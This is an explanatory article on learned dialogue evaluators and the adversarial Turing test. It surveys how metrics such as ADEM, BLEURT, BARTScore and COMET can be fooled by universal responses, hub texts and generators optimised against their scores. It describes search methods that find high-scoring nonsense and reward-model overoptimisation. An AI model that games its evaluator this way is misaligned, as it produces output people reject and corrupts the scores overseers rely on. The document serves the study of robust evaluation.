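# Adversarial Turing Tests: Training Dialogue Evaluators That Resist High-Scoring Nonsense

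## What a learned dialogue evaluator is and how one can be attacked

A learned dialogue evaluator is a machine-learning model that reads a conversation and a proposed reply, then scores the reply in place of a human judge. Researchers use such evaluators to compare chatbots, to pick the best of several candidate replies, and to supply the training signal for a chatbot. The adversarial Turing test (ATT) is a way to train an evaluator that is hard to fool. The evaluator learns to tell human replies from machine replies while a second model learns to write replies that pass for human. Gao, Zhang and colleagues proposed it in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021) because evaluators that learn from a fixed set of examples can give high scores to nonsense.

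The main reason to use an automatic score is that human evaluation takes money and effort. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* that researchers running a study with human judges have to recruit, pay and instruct participants, prepare realistic tasks, and cope with large differences between participants. A developer who tries a hundred versions of a chatbot cannot run such a study for each one. An automatic score is cheap and repeatable, but it is only useful if it agrees with the judgments people would have made.

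### Why overlap with a model answer misleads

Gao and colleagues print several replies to a conversation that opens with "Why does anything exist?" A person wrote, "Well, some philosophers have dealt with it, but I have never left satisfied." DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot model, produced "Seems like a good debate topic." A program that just copies a line of the conversation returned "Why does anything exist?" A generator that had learned to fool an evaluator produced a reply beginning "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother". Any reader can tell the good replies from the bad ones in a few seconds.

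The older automatic metrics are reference-based, meaning they compare a reply with a reference answer, usually the one a person gave. The best known is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. For runs of one to (usually) four words, it computes the fraction of runs of each length in the reply that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of these fractions and multiplies it by a penalty if the reply is shorter than the reference.

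With the human reply above as the reference, the DialoGPT reply has a BLEU score of 0 because it shares no words with the reference. The parroted question and the pseudo-biblical nonsense also score 0. "I have never left Ohio" repeats four consecutive words of the reference and scores about 0.14, the highest of these scores.

BLEU works better for translation because a sentence has fairly few reasonable translations, and a good one will probably share words with the reference. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) make this comparison in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* and also object that overlap metrics ignore the conversation. If the opening question were "Should schools ban phones?", the debate-topic reply would still fit and the one about philosophers would be odd, but the overlap between the two would not change.

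In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) compared automatic metrics with human ratings. Volunteers from a computer science department rated five replies to each of 40 contexts on a scale of 1 to 5. Half the contexts came from Twitter and half from a technical-support forum for the Ubuntu operating system. The rank correlation with human ratings (1 means the same ordering, 0 no relation) for BLEU with runs of up to four words was 0.34 on Twitter and 0.12 on Ubuntu, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between two random halves of the human judges was about 0.95. Each dataset had only 100 replies, and the Twitter figure was probably too high, since Lowe and colleagues got 0.05 on 4,104 Twitter replies.

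Despite these problems, BLEU is still the most frequent automatic metric in work on dialogue generation, according to *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), a survey of six years of papers from four language-processing conferences. More reference answers per context would help somewhat, but nobody can collect all the good answers to a question like "Why does anything exist?", and the difficulty grows with the number of speakers. *MPCEval* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls reference-based metrics "fundamentally inadequate" for group conversations.

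### Scoring without a reference

When a chatbot talks to a live user, no reference reply exists. A reference-free evaluator takes only the conversation so far (the context) and the chatbot's reply as input. Most of these evaluators are classifiers whose output serves directly as the metric, according to the short literature survey in *BoK* (2025).

In 2016, Liu and colleagues named the two main options for what the classifier could learn to predict. One is to collect human ratings and train a model to reproduce them. ADEM, built by Lowe and colleagues, is an early example, though it is not reference-free because it also reads a reference answer. The other option is to train a discriminator to tell human-written replies from machine-generated ones. Its score is roughly its confidence that a person wrote the reply.

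The discriminator has a large practical advantage because its training data needs no manual labeling. Any logged human conversation supplies positive examples, and any chatbot supplies negative ones. But it measures whether a reply sounds human, which is slightly different from whether the reply is good. A lazy, unhelpful human reply should score high, and an excellent machine reply should score low if anything reveals that a machine wrote it. This difference hardly mattered while chatbots mostly wrote bad replies, because the replies that sounded human were largely the same ones that were good.

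A third approach, prompting a general language model to grade replies, has spread since 2023. Yang and colleagues found such judges in 46% of the 2025 papers they analysed and human evaluation in 43%. Only 16% of that year's papers explicitly checked the judge against human judgement. This check matters because human judgement is the standard for all of these methods. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) points out that "quality" in this field has in practice meant agreement with human preferences.

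### Turing's test with a classifier as the judge

A discriminator is a model that takes the place of the human interrogator in a Turing test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman to work out which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that became standard, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

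In the automated version, a trained classifier replaces the human interrogator. Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, tried this on the model behind Smart Reply, Google's feature for suggesting short answers to emails. They took real pairs of message and reply, replaced the reply with a machine-generated one in half of them, and trained a neural network to detect the replacements. It was right 62.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It detected known weaknesses of the Smart Reply model, such as replies of the wrong length and too many thank-yous. But it relied so heavily on length that it favoured long replies even when they were incoherent, and Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that people would prefer a chatbot that was better at fooling it.

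An accuracy of 50% could mean that the machine's replies are indistinguishable from human ones, or that the classifier is no better than a coin flip. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar problem. It compared several ways of producing replies, one of which was to draw each word at random according to the model's probabilities. This method gave output like "objects pick objects up objects", yet it fooled the evaluator 37% of the time, compared with 10% for the best purpose-trained generator. Ranking the methods by fooling rate alone would therefore put the incoherent replies ahead.

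To address this, they tested the evaluator itself on cases with a known right answer. In one such case, it had to tell human dialogues from dialogues assembled from random utterances, where a perfect evaluator would make no mistakes. They also trained a classifier to tell each generator's replies from human replies picked at random from elsewhere. It was right 95% of the time for the purpose-trained generator but only 68% for the random-drawing one, so much of the random-drawing generator's apparent success came from its replies resembling randomly picked ones.

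Human interrogators, meanwhile, have become much less able to tell machines from people. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants talked to a person and a machine at once, and they judged GPT-4.5, prompted to act human, to be the person 73% of the time. Judges in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish-language test, did no better than chance.

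### Generators that learn from the score

An evaluator's score can also be used to train the model it grades, an arrangement that became popular in image generation. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator produces samples. The discriminator sees a mix of real and generated samples and estimates the probability that each is real. The paper compares the two networks to counterfeiters and police, each forcing the other to improve. Ideally, training ends with the generated samples following the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator outputting one half for every sample.

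Goodfellow and colleagues also worked out what the best possible discriminator does against a generator that stays put. Put in terms of dialogue, its score for a reply x is

D(x) = p_human(x) / (p_human(x) + p_machine(x))

where the two p's are the probabilities that a person and the machine, respectively, would write x in that context. If people give some reply once in a hundred times and the machine gives it three times in a hundred, the ideal score is 0.25.

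For a reply that neither a person nor DialoGPT would ever write, the fraction is zero over zero, and the proof notes that the discriminator does not need to be defined there. A real network still returns a number, which could be 0.02 or 0.98 because the training examples don't directly constrain it. "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother" is roughly this kind of reply, since people do not answer questions that way and neither does DialoGPT on its own. Most strings of words are like this, so an attacker has many to search for a high score.

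Finding one requires a search method. With images, a GAN can pass the discriminator's error back through the picture to the generator, because a pixel can get slightly brighter. A word can't be changed slightly, such as by moving "debate" 1% of the way towards "question". Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to increase that reward. In their system, the generator writes a reply and the reward is the discriminator's score.

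The particular adjustment rule they used is a policy gradient. It goes roughly like this. The generator writes several replies to "Why does anything exist?", and suppose the evaluator scores four of them at 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5. Training then makes the first reply more probable, in proportion to its surplus of 0.4, leaves the second alone, and makes the other two less probable, the last one most of all. After many repetitions over many contexts, the generator mostly writes the sort of thing that scores well. (Using the average of a batch as the baseline is the choice of Gao and colleagues; Li and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate it.)

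The procedure needs only the evaluator's scores, not access to its inner workings, and it doesn't separately check whether the replies are good. If the evaluator gave the 0.9 to the nonsense about Jesus's brother, the generator learns to write more replies like it.

A generator trained in this way to get high scores from an evaluator is an attacker. The training works like that of a GAN, but the goal can be reversed. People usually build a GAN to get a good generator and discard the discriminator after training. ATT instead aims to produce a good discriminator, and uses the attackers to supply it with hard examples.

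### Edited replies and replies written from scratch

Most research on adversarial examples, meaning inputs built to make a model go wrong, deals with small edits. The attacker takes an input that the model handles correctly and changes some pixels in an image, or a few characters or words in a text. For example, "Seems like a good debate topic" might become "Seems like a good debaet topic". *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that an even cruder change, reversing the order of the words, could confuse ADEM.

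Small edits are also convenient for the defender because they don't change the correct label. The defender can edit existing training examples, keep their labels, and train on the result. This protects the evaluator against slightly altered versions of replies it has already seen.

An attacker composes an unrestricted adversarial example from scratch instead of altering an existing input. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), Song, Shu and colleagues trained a generator to produce images of a chosen class, using digits, house numbers and faces, then searched its output for images that a target classifier got wrong. Human judges confirmed that the images belonged to the intended class. The attack got past strong defences, including some with mathematical guarantees, because those defences covered only small changes to existing images. *Adaptive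 Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) calls such changes a "vanishingly small fraction" of the possible attacks.

A dialogue generator trained with reinforcement learning is an unrestricted attacker by default, because all it does is write whole replies. Song and colleagues needed people to confirm what their images showed, but an evaluator that tells human from machine can be trained on the attacker's replies without human labeling, since every one of them is machine-written. If the evaluator is meant to score quality instead, a person has to check the attacker's high-scoring replies, because they might really be good.

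A dialogue evaluator's scores have to stay accurate even when someone optimises replies to raise them. Training on a fixed dataset does not ensure this, because an attacker can write replies unlike any in the dataset.

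## How supervised evaluators come to score nonsense highly

Lowe and colleagues trained the evaluator ADEM on human ratings. Two years after its publication, Sai and colleagues found that it usually scored one fixed phrase, "fantastic! how are you?", higher than the reply a person had written. ADEM's design is long out of date, but the two papers describe it in enough detail to work out where the inflated scores came from.

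### How ADEM computes a score

ADEM takes three texts as input: the context, a reference reply and the reply to be scored. A recurrent neural network, which processes text one piece at a time, converts each of them into a vector of 50 numbers. With c for the context's vector, r for the reference's and r̂ for that of the reply, the formula is

score(c, r, r̂) = (cᵀM r̂ + rᵀN r̂ − α) / β

M and N are 50-by-50 matrices that training adjusts. The first term is large when the reply's vector, after M transforms it, matches the context's vector. The second term compares the reply with the reference in the same way, using N. The constants α and β put the initial scores between 1 and 5.

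To get training data, Lowe and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rate 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations. The replies came from two systems that look up existing messages, one neural generator, and people who wrote new ones. Of these, 2,872 rated replies went into training, which minimises

L = Σᵢ [score(cᵢ, rᵢ, r̂ᵢ) − humanᵢ]² + γ‖θ‖₂

The sum adds up the squared differences between ADEM's scores and the human ratings over the training examples. θ stands for the entries of M and N, and the last term discourages large values. θ does not include the recurrent network, which had been trained earlier as part of a chatbot and was then kept fixed. The ratings could therefore change how ADEM weighs the 50 numbers, but not which replies get similar numbers.

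On 616 replies kept out of training, ADEM's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.43, well above BLEU's 0.06 but still far from human agreement.

### Scores that hardly respond to the reply

Sai and colleagues ran ADEM on a different set of Twitter conversations, in which every reply had an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 from three annotators. ADEM's mean score for these replies was 2.75, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Similar scores are reasonable when all the replies are good, but they should be near the top of the scale.

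They next changed the replies and scored them again. Repeating the context back as the reply, which is nearly always a bad answer, raised the mean to 3.03. Other changes had these effects:

| Reply submitted | Mean score | Share of cases scoring above the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original human reply | 2.75 | – |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64.41% |
| Only nouns, pronouns and verbs kept | 2.80 | 56.71% |
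| Only nouns kept | 2.73 | 50.64% |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 48.66% |
| Words in random order | 2.73 | 47.02% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 86.93% |

People rated a sample of the replies without punctuation 4.83 on average, so a small change in score would be acceptable for those replies. They rated replies reduced to nouns, pronouns and verbs only 2.78, yet ADEM scored more than half of these higher than the originals.

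The figure for reversed word order is close to chance, which suggests that ADEM failed to detect that backwards sentences were worse rather than preferring them. "Fantastic! how are you?" is a more serious problem because ADEM strongly favours it almost regardless of the conversation. A fixed reply that scores highly in any context is called a universal response, and a chatbot trained on the score can learn to give it every time, ignoring the conversation. This one is fairly weak, since 3.18 is a middling score in absolute terms, but a generator can still learn it if it outscores the alternatives.

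### Searching for high-scoring replies

Besides altering replies in ways they guessed might confuse ADEM, Sai and colleagues searched directly for high scores. They used ADEM's parameters to compute how a slight change to each number in the reply's vector would affect the score, then repeatedly moved the vector in the direction that raised the score. The resulting vectors scored between 4.6 and 4.9.

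There may be no text that produces the target vector, so the researchers took 470,000 Twitter replies from customer-service conversations, found about 400 whose vectors were close to the target, and kept the one that ADEM scored highest. This raised the mean score from 2.75 to 3.62. Scoring all 470,000 replies and keeping the highest-scoring one raised it to 3.93.

In one conversation, a speaker mentions getting over a cold. The original reply, a hope that the cold would clear up soon, scored 2.9 from ADEM and 5 from a human judge. The search found "sure, you can get an autographed one right here", followed by a link, which scored 3.9 from ADEM and 1 from the human. Over 250 samples, people gave the top-scored replies an average of 1.9. Annotators were also supposed to rank the five highest-scoring replies for each conversation, but most were so bad that the annotators often had no preference.

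All of these replies came from real Twitter exchanges. A filter for garbled text would have missed most of them, because they were nonsense only in the conversations they ended up in.

### The argument from linearity

Sai and colleagues traced part of the problem to ADEM's formula. Once the context and the reference are fixed, everything in it except r̂ is a constant, so it reduces to

score(r̂) = aᵀr̂ − b, with a = (Mᵀc + Nᵀr) / β and b = α / β

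The score is linear in r̂, the reply's vector, so each of the vector's 50 numbers adds to the score or subtracts from it at a constant rate. Moving the vector in the direction of a raises the score, however far it has already moved.

Suppose each reply's vector has two numbers, x and y, instead of 50, and the formula for some conversation is 3 + 0.5x − 0.2y. A sensible reply at (0.4, 1) scores 3. An irrelevant one at (2, 0) scores 4, and one at (4, 0) would score 5. Because the formula is linear, the score keeps rising with x, even if no sensible reply has an x above 1.

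Their second point concerns replies whose vectors lie between those of two good replies. If the good replies score s₁ and s₂, a vector that is a fraction t of the way from the first to the second scores

s = s₁ + t(s₂ − s₁)

(The version in their paper subtracts b once more than it should, but the argument works without the extra subtraction.) If both good replies score 4, so does every vector on the line between them. For example, "I didn't finish my assignment" and "Yeah, but will it rain tonight?" are both fine answers to "Do you want to watch a movie today?" If ADEM scores both highly, it must also give a high score to any nonsense whose vector falls between theirs. This matters more in dialogue than in translation because good replies can have so little in common.

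The argument shows that some vectors must get undeserved scores, but not that any text produces those vectors. A good enough network could in principle put all the nonsense replies on the low-scoring side. ADEM's network was unlikely to do this because it never learned from the ratings. The search then confirmed that some real replies got undeserved scores, although they scored well below the highest-scoring vectors.

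Sai and colleagues also blamed the formula for the bunched scores. They cited work on other models which found that multiplying vectors together, as ADEM does, leads to vectors that point in similar directions, and they measured this clustering in ADEM's reply vectors. But training on the ratings could not have caused the clustering, because the network that produced the vectors was fixed.

Lowe and colleagues attributed the bunching more simply to the squared error in the training loss. If a reply is equally likely to deserve a 1 or a 5, predicting 3 minimises the expected squared error. The standard deviation of a least-squares model's predictions should be about the standard deviation of the ratings multiplied by the model's correlation with them. In the data from *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators* (Zhao, Lala and Kawahara, 2020), ADEM's correlation with human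 ratings was 0.34 and the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.42, which implies a standard deviation of 0.48 for ADEM's scores. The actual figure was 0.51. So the bunching seems to result mostly from ADEM's limited ability to predict quality ratings. It would also be harmless if good replies reliably scored 2.8 and bad ones 2.7, because only the order matters when choosing between replies.

### Limited training coverage

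A more general explanation, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that ADEM's training loss covers only the 2,872 rated replies. If ADEM gives one of them the wrong score, the loss goes up and training corrects it, along with the scores of similar replies. For a reply unlike any of them, the loss is the same whether ADEM gives it a 1 or a 5. The training replies came from only four sources, none of which produced reversed sentences or the same phrase in response to every message.

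Lowe and colleagues reported some evidence of this in their paper. They retrained ADEM four times, each time leaving out one source of replies and then testing it on that source. The average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.15, and for one of the retrieval systems it was 0.03. Part of the drop from 0.43 probably comes from testing on a single source at a time, because telling good sources from bad ones is easier than ranking replies within a source. But a developer testing a new chatbot also needs to score replies from a single source that the evaluator hasn't seen.

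In a retrospective for ML Retrospectives, Lowe attributed ADEM's poor generalisation to the small dataset and a bias towards short replies. The crowdworkers who wrote the human replies had kept them as short as they could, so shortness correlated with quality in the data. A student's informal check on 84 handmade replies found that ADEM gave short replies an average of 3.5 whether or not they were relevant. It gave 2.9 to replies labelled "trash" and 3.1 to the true ones. Lowe also disclosed that ADEM's scores had not correlated with human ratings at all on the Twitter data from the earlier study by Liu and colleagues, a test the original paper left out.

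Adding an optimiser makes the gaps in the training data much more damaging. Suppose a very good evaluator scores only one irrelevant reply in 10,000 two points too high. A test set of 616 replies will probably contain no such reply, and the evaluator's correlation with human ratings, which mostly reflects its typical error, will look excellent. A search through 470,000 irrelevant replies will come across about 47 of these overrated replies and return one of them, because it picks whichever reply scores highest.

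A generator trained on the score can exploit an evaluator's errors much further than a search through a fixed list can, because it can write new replies. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found the same pattern in reward models, the evaluators whose scores train language models. Reward models that performed about equally well on familiar data could give very different rewards once a language model had been optimised against one of them. The familiar data had not been enough to determine how they would score unfamiliar replies.

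More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily fill the gaps. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) found that several trained dialogue evaluators were very good at rejecting random replies from other conversations but accepted most of the irrelevant replies that people had written to fool them.

### Universal translations

Experiments in machine translation show that evaluators more complex than ADEM's linear formula can also be vulnerable. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems to maximise the scores of several metrics, including BLEURT and BARTScore. BLEURT uses the language model BERT to compare a translation with a reference, and was trained on human ratings. BARTScore was not trained on ratings and uses the probability that the language model BART assigns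 to a text.

They first trained each translation system in the ordinary way, on human translations, and then fine-tuned it with minimum risk training. For each source sentence x, the system proposes 12 candidate translations ŷ. Training then minimises

R(θ) = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σ_ŷ P(ŷ | x; θ) Δ(ŷ, y)

where P is the probability that the system gives to a candidate, y is the reference, and Δ is a penalty that gets smaller as the metric's score gets higher. To reduce the total, the system has to move probability towards high-scoring candidates. This is close to the policy-gradient method described earlier.

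On English-to-German translation with BLEURT as the metric, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The system had begun translating unrelated sentences as a German hotel review, which opens "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" (roughly, "the hotel's location was basically excellent") and then praises the staff with a word that doesn't exist. The system produced this exact text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a near-copy for another 386. The review scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation.

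BARTScore had universal translations too. A German-to-English system trained on it often produced the word "Mallorca!" over and over. Training on BARTScore ruined the output in five of the six language directions that Yan and colleagues tried, whereas training on BLEURT did so mainly for translation from English into German or Chinese. Other metrics were more robust, including COMET, which, like BLEURT, learned from human ratings. Yan and colleagues warned, however, that their method finds flaws by comparing metrics and would miss any flaw that all the metrics share.

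They suggest two causes. The first is bias in the training data. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews with sentences like "The room was clean and comfortable", so the translation system could already produce such text easily. BLEURT's training data came partly from similar translation corpora, and its developers had added a large amount of synthetic data, which may have amplified the bias. This is plausible, but nobody retrained BLEURT without the hotel reviews to see if the problem went away. The bias may better explain why the system arrived at this particular text than why BLEURT scored it so highly.

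The second cause of high scores for nonsense is how a metric works. BARTScore scores text by how probable it is under a language model, and simple repetition can be very probable. More balanced training data would not necessarily fix this.

Their remedy was to add information about individual words, and they tried two ways of doing it. One was to mix minimum risk training with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the system for predicting each word of the human translation:

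L = λ L_MRT + (1 − λ) L_NLL

L_MRT is the minimum-risk loss and L_NLL is the ordinary loss. Setting λ to 0.4 or 0.6 worked best, raising scores on the metrics trained on human ratings while scores on the others stayed about the same. This keeps the translation system close to human translations, but it doesn't change BLEURT, which would still give the hotel review the same score.

The other way was to combine BLEURT with a second metric. Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of the output sentences, which is low when a system keeps repeating itself. It was 6.58 with BLEURT alone and 11.55 when they added either COMET or BERTScore, which compares texts word by word. The human translations also had an entropy of 11.55, about the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so they contained hardly any repeats. With BLEURT and COMET together, the scores on COMET and on a similar metric, UniTE, rose by about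 14.5%.

These results show that the collapse stopped, but they are weaker evidence that the translations got better, because a system can produce 3,003 different translations that are all bad. COMET was one of the metrics being optimised, UniTE builds on the same language model as COMET, and the study had no human ratings of the new translations. Combining metrics works best when they make different mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining evaluators helps when they are unbiased and err independently, but notes that it can't remove errors they all share. Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors even among reward models that started from separately trained language models.

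### Which faults belonged to the old design

Newer designs fixed some of ADEM's faults. Zhao and colleagues built a reference-free dialogue evaluator on RoBERTa, a language model that processes the context and the reply together. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.26, close to the human 1.42, and correlated with human ratings at 0.64. The network also learned from the ratings, and the score was no longer a linear function of a fixed reply vector, so the linearity argument doesn't apply.

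They reported finding no "magic responses" that always scored highly. But they described no systematic search for one, and *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports that every trained metric it tested failed to detect degenerate replies.

Evaluators that take a reference as input depend on it, and this is still true of modern ones. When Sai and colleagues swapped the reference with a poor machine-generated reply, so that ADEM graded the good reply against the bad one, ADEM gave a mean score of 2.6. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) reports a related test on COMET. Replacing the source sentence lowered the average score from 0.88 to 0.84, while replacing the reference lowered it to 0.45, even though the translation was still correct.

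Removing the reference can lead an evaluator to score copied input highly. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) tested a reference-free version of COMET by submitting the untranslated source sentence as its own translation. The copy scored 0.126 on average, while a good translation scored 0.114. ADEM had similarly scored a repeated context above a real reply.

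Universal responses also exist for evaluators that don't score linearly. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, found one for a later version of COMET, using a search much like the one against ADEM. They optimised a vector, converted it into text with a second model, and replaced individual tokens (words or pieces of words) whenever a replacement raised the score. For English to Japanese, the result was a meaningless string that mixed Japanese with Chinese, Thai and Burmese characters. On a test set not used in the search, this string scored 79.1 out of 100 when submitted as the translation of every sentence. A real translation system scored 71.4.

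## Deciding what the evaluator predicts and training its first version

Gao and colleagues built ATT's evaluator by further training DialogRPT, a set of models for ranking replies that they had developed with another colleague a year earlier. DialogRPT was trained on 133 million pairs of replies, mostly comments from the discussion site Reddit (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*). A developer without such a model has to decide what the evaluator should predict before collecting any data.

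### Human origin or rated quality

Training a discriminator avoids paying for human ratings, but replies that sound human are not always good. The early experiments give some idea of how much sounding human and being good differ as targets.

Kannan and Vinyals sampled 100 replies to each of 100 emails from the Smart Reply model, then ranked the replies twice, by the discriminator's score and by the probability the model assigned them. Among replies of the same length, the average rank correlation was −0.02. The discriminator scored "Ya" above "Yes", which may help to detect Smart Reply but isn't evidence that "Ya" is the better answer.

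They also pointed out a case where the two targets conflict. Replies drawn at random from a model's probabilities are harder for a discriminator to detect than replies found by searching for the most probable wording, but people usually find that some searching improves the replies. A developer who followed the discriminator could therefore choose the worse setting.

In *Adversarial Evaluation for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, Bruni and Fernández (2017) gave a discriminator and human annotators the same task of telling real dialogue passages from fake ones. They trained the discriminator on 3.3 million passages from films, subtitles and telephone calls, and made the fake examples by replacing the last line with a random one. Three annotators then judged each of 900 passages. Agreement among the annotators was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The discriminator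 agreed with the majority of annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other on the film and subtitle passages (0.26 and 0.30), but hardly at all on the telephone calls (0.07).

Agreement was worse when the fake lines came from a chatbot. The annotators were at chance, with accuracies between 47% and 52%, and accepted most of the chatbot's lines as real. The discriminator got 57% to 70% right, but its agreement with the annotators ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. With only 30 chatbot lines per source, the individual figures are rough, but the discriminator seems to have used cues that people did not notice. Such cues are weak evidence of whether a person would like the reply.

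Human judges are still an inconsistent standard for this task. *DIAL* (2025), which trains discriminators to tell real conversations from simulated ones, also asked people to pick the real conversation from a pair. Their success depended on how well they knew each simulator's quirks, so the study used a fixed panel of experienced annotators. Even then, agreement between the annotators' rankings of four simulators was 0.39, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

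DialogRPT provides better evidence for using human origin, because it includes models for both targets. Three of its models predict how Reddit users react to a comment: how many direct replies it gets, how long the discussion under it becomes, and how many more upvotes than downvotes it receives. Other models estimate how human-like a reply is. To combine them, Gao and colleagues used

preference = human-likeness × (w₁ · upvotes + w₂ · length of discussion + w₃ · direct replies)

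where each term is a model's score and the weights w come from a small set of human judgments. For that set, five judges looked at each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies and chose the one they would rather send or receive. The three reaction models together predicted the preferred reply with an accuracy of 0.629. Including the human-likeness term raised this to 0.792.

The human-likeness model helped even though a machine wrote both replies in each pair, because the more human-sounding reply was usually the better one. The paper doesn't report the model's accuracy on its own, but combining it with any one of the reaction models gave 0.749 to 0.762, so human-likeness probably accounts for most of the accuracy.

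The same model did little better than chance at choosing between two human comments. It picked the one with more upvotes 52% of the time, and the one with more replies or a longer discussion 56% of the time. Upvotes are a noisy measure of quality because early comments and comments in popular threads get more of them. DialogRPT reduces this problem by comparing only comments that answer the same post and appeared within an hour of each other. The reaction models still got 68% to 76% of these comparisons right, so upvotes and replies contain a learnable signal that human-likeness misses.

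Whether a human wrote the reply is therefore a reasonable thing to predict while the machine's replies have obvious faults, but a poor basis for ranking replies that are already good. A developer can make this target track quality somewhat more closely by choosing better human examples. When Gao and colleagues trained against machine replies, they used 5.3 million highly rated human comments as the positive examples.

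### Choosing the negative examples

An evaluator learns whichever differences separate the good examples from the bad ones in its training data. The easiest bad examples to collect are real replies taken at random from other conversations. They differ from the true reply mainly in topic, so an evaluator can do well by checking whether the reply is on topic.

A classifier trained on machine-written replies learns something different from one trained on random replies. Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT-human-vs-rand*, the public page for the human-vs-random classifier, lists scores for replies to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), including 0.027 for "He is a great basketball player" and 0.631 for "Me too!" On Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT-human-vs-machine*, the page for the other classifier, "Me too!" gets a similar 0.605, but "I'm not sure if it's a good idea" gets 0.000. That reply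 has no particular topic, and noncommittal sentences like it are typical of DialoGPT.

Gao and colleagues tested how well training on one kind of negative carries over to the other. They measured pairwise accuracy, or how often the evaluator scores the human reply above the bad reply to the same context.

| Negatives used in training | Accuracy against random replies | Accuracy against machine replies |
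|---|---|---|
| Random only | 0.843 | 0.413 |
| Random and machine | 0.864 | 0.880 |

The model trained only on random replies did worse than chance against DialoGPT, scoring the machine's reply higher in most pairs. DialoGPT tends to stay on topic, often more obviously than a person does, and this model had only learned to score on-topic replies highly. Adding machine replies to the training data fixed this without hurting performance on random ones. But all these machine replies came from DialoGPT, so the 0.880 result doesn't show that the model would recognise replies from another generator.

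Random negatives have the same weakness outside dialogue. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) trained a model to recognise when two answers to a question agree. The chance that the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one was 0.705 when the negatives were answers to other questions and 0.759 when they were different answers to the same question. The paper's explanation is that the topic alone is often enough to rule out an answer to another question.

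One advantage of random negatives is that they are rarely good replies by accident. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, annotators checked 500 of them, after short replies that might fit anywhere had been excluded, and found 95% irrelevant. Negatives chosen because they resemble good answers are riskier. According to *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey of the same problem in search engines, looking for difficult negatives often turns up unlabelled correct answers, which teach the model to treat correct answers as wrong.

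#### Misleading replies written by people

The study that checked the random negatives also created DailyDialog++, a dataset of everyday English conversations for which people wrote deliberately difficult negatives. Annotators picked words from each conversation and used them, or related words, in replies that made no sense there. In one conversation, a speaker boasts that push-ups are "a piece of cake" and claims to do 30 a minute. The misleading replies include "Push up the window and look out for a minute" and an offer of cake before the gym.

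Two other annotators checked each reply and removed or rewrote any that could pass as an answer, and another person made a final check. The resulting dataset has five misleading replies for each of 11,429 contexts and five good replies for each of 19,071 contexts.

The researchers then trained several evaluators on different mixtures of negatives. DEB is a version of the language model BERT that they had further trained on 727 million Reddit exchanges. BERT+DNN leaves BERT unchanged and trains a small network on top of it. The table gives the percentages of good and bad replies that each evaluator classified correctly.

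| Evaluator | Negatives used in training | Good vs random | Good vs misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | Random | 88.3 | 66.8 |
| DEB | Misleading | 86.2 | 82.0 |
| DEB | Both | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| BERT+DNN | Random | 74.7 | 60.1 |
| BERT+DNN | Misleading | 60.5 | 87.7 |
| BERT+DNN | Both | 73.9 | 86.6 |

Training on misleading replies alone made BERT+DNN much worse at rejecting random ones. An evaluator that never sees off-topic replies in training doesn't necessarily learn to reject them, even though they should be easier to reject than misleading ones. The two evaluators did well on both tests only after training on both kinds of reply.

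Adding just 500 misleading replies, about 1% of those available, to DEB's random negatives raised the share of misleading replies it identified from 45.6% to 70.9% and slightly lowered its accuracy on good replies. Part of the gain might come from learning to penalise length as a shortcut, since the misleading replies average 13.8 words and the good replies 10.1.

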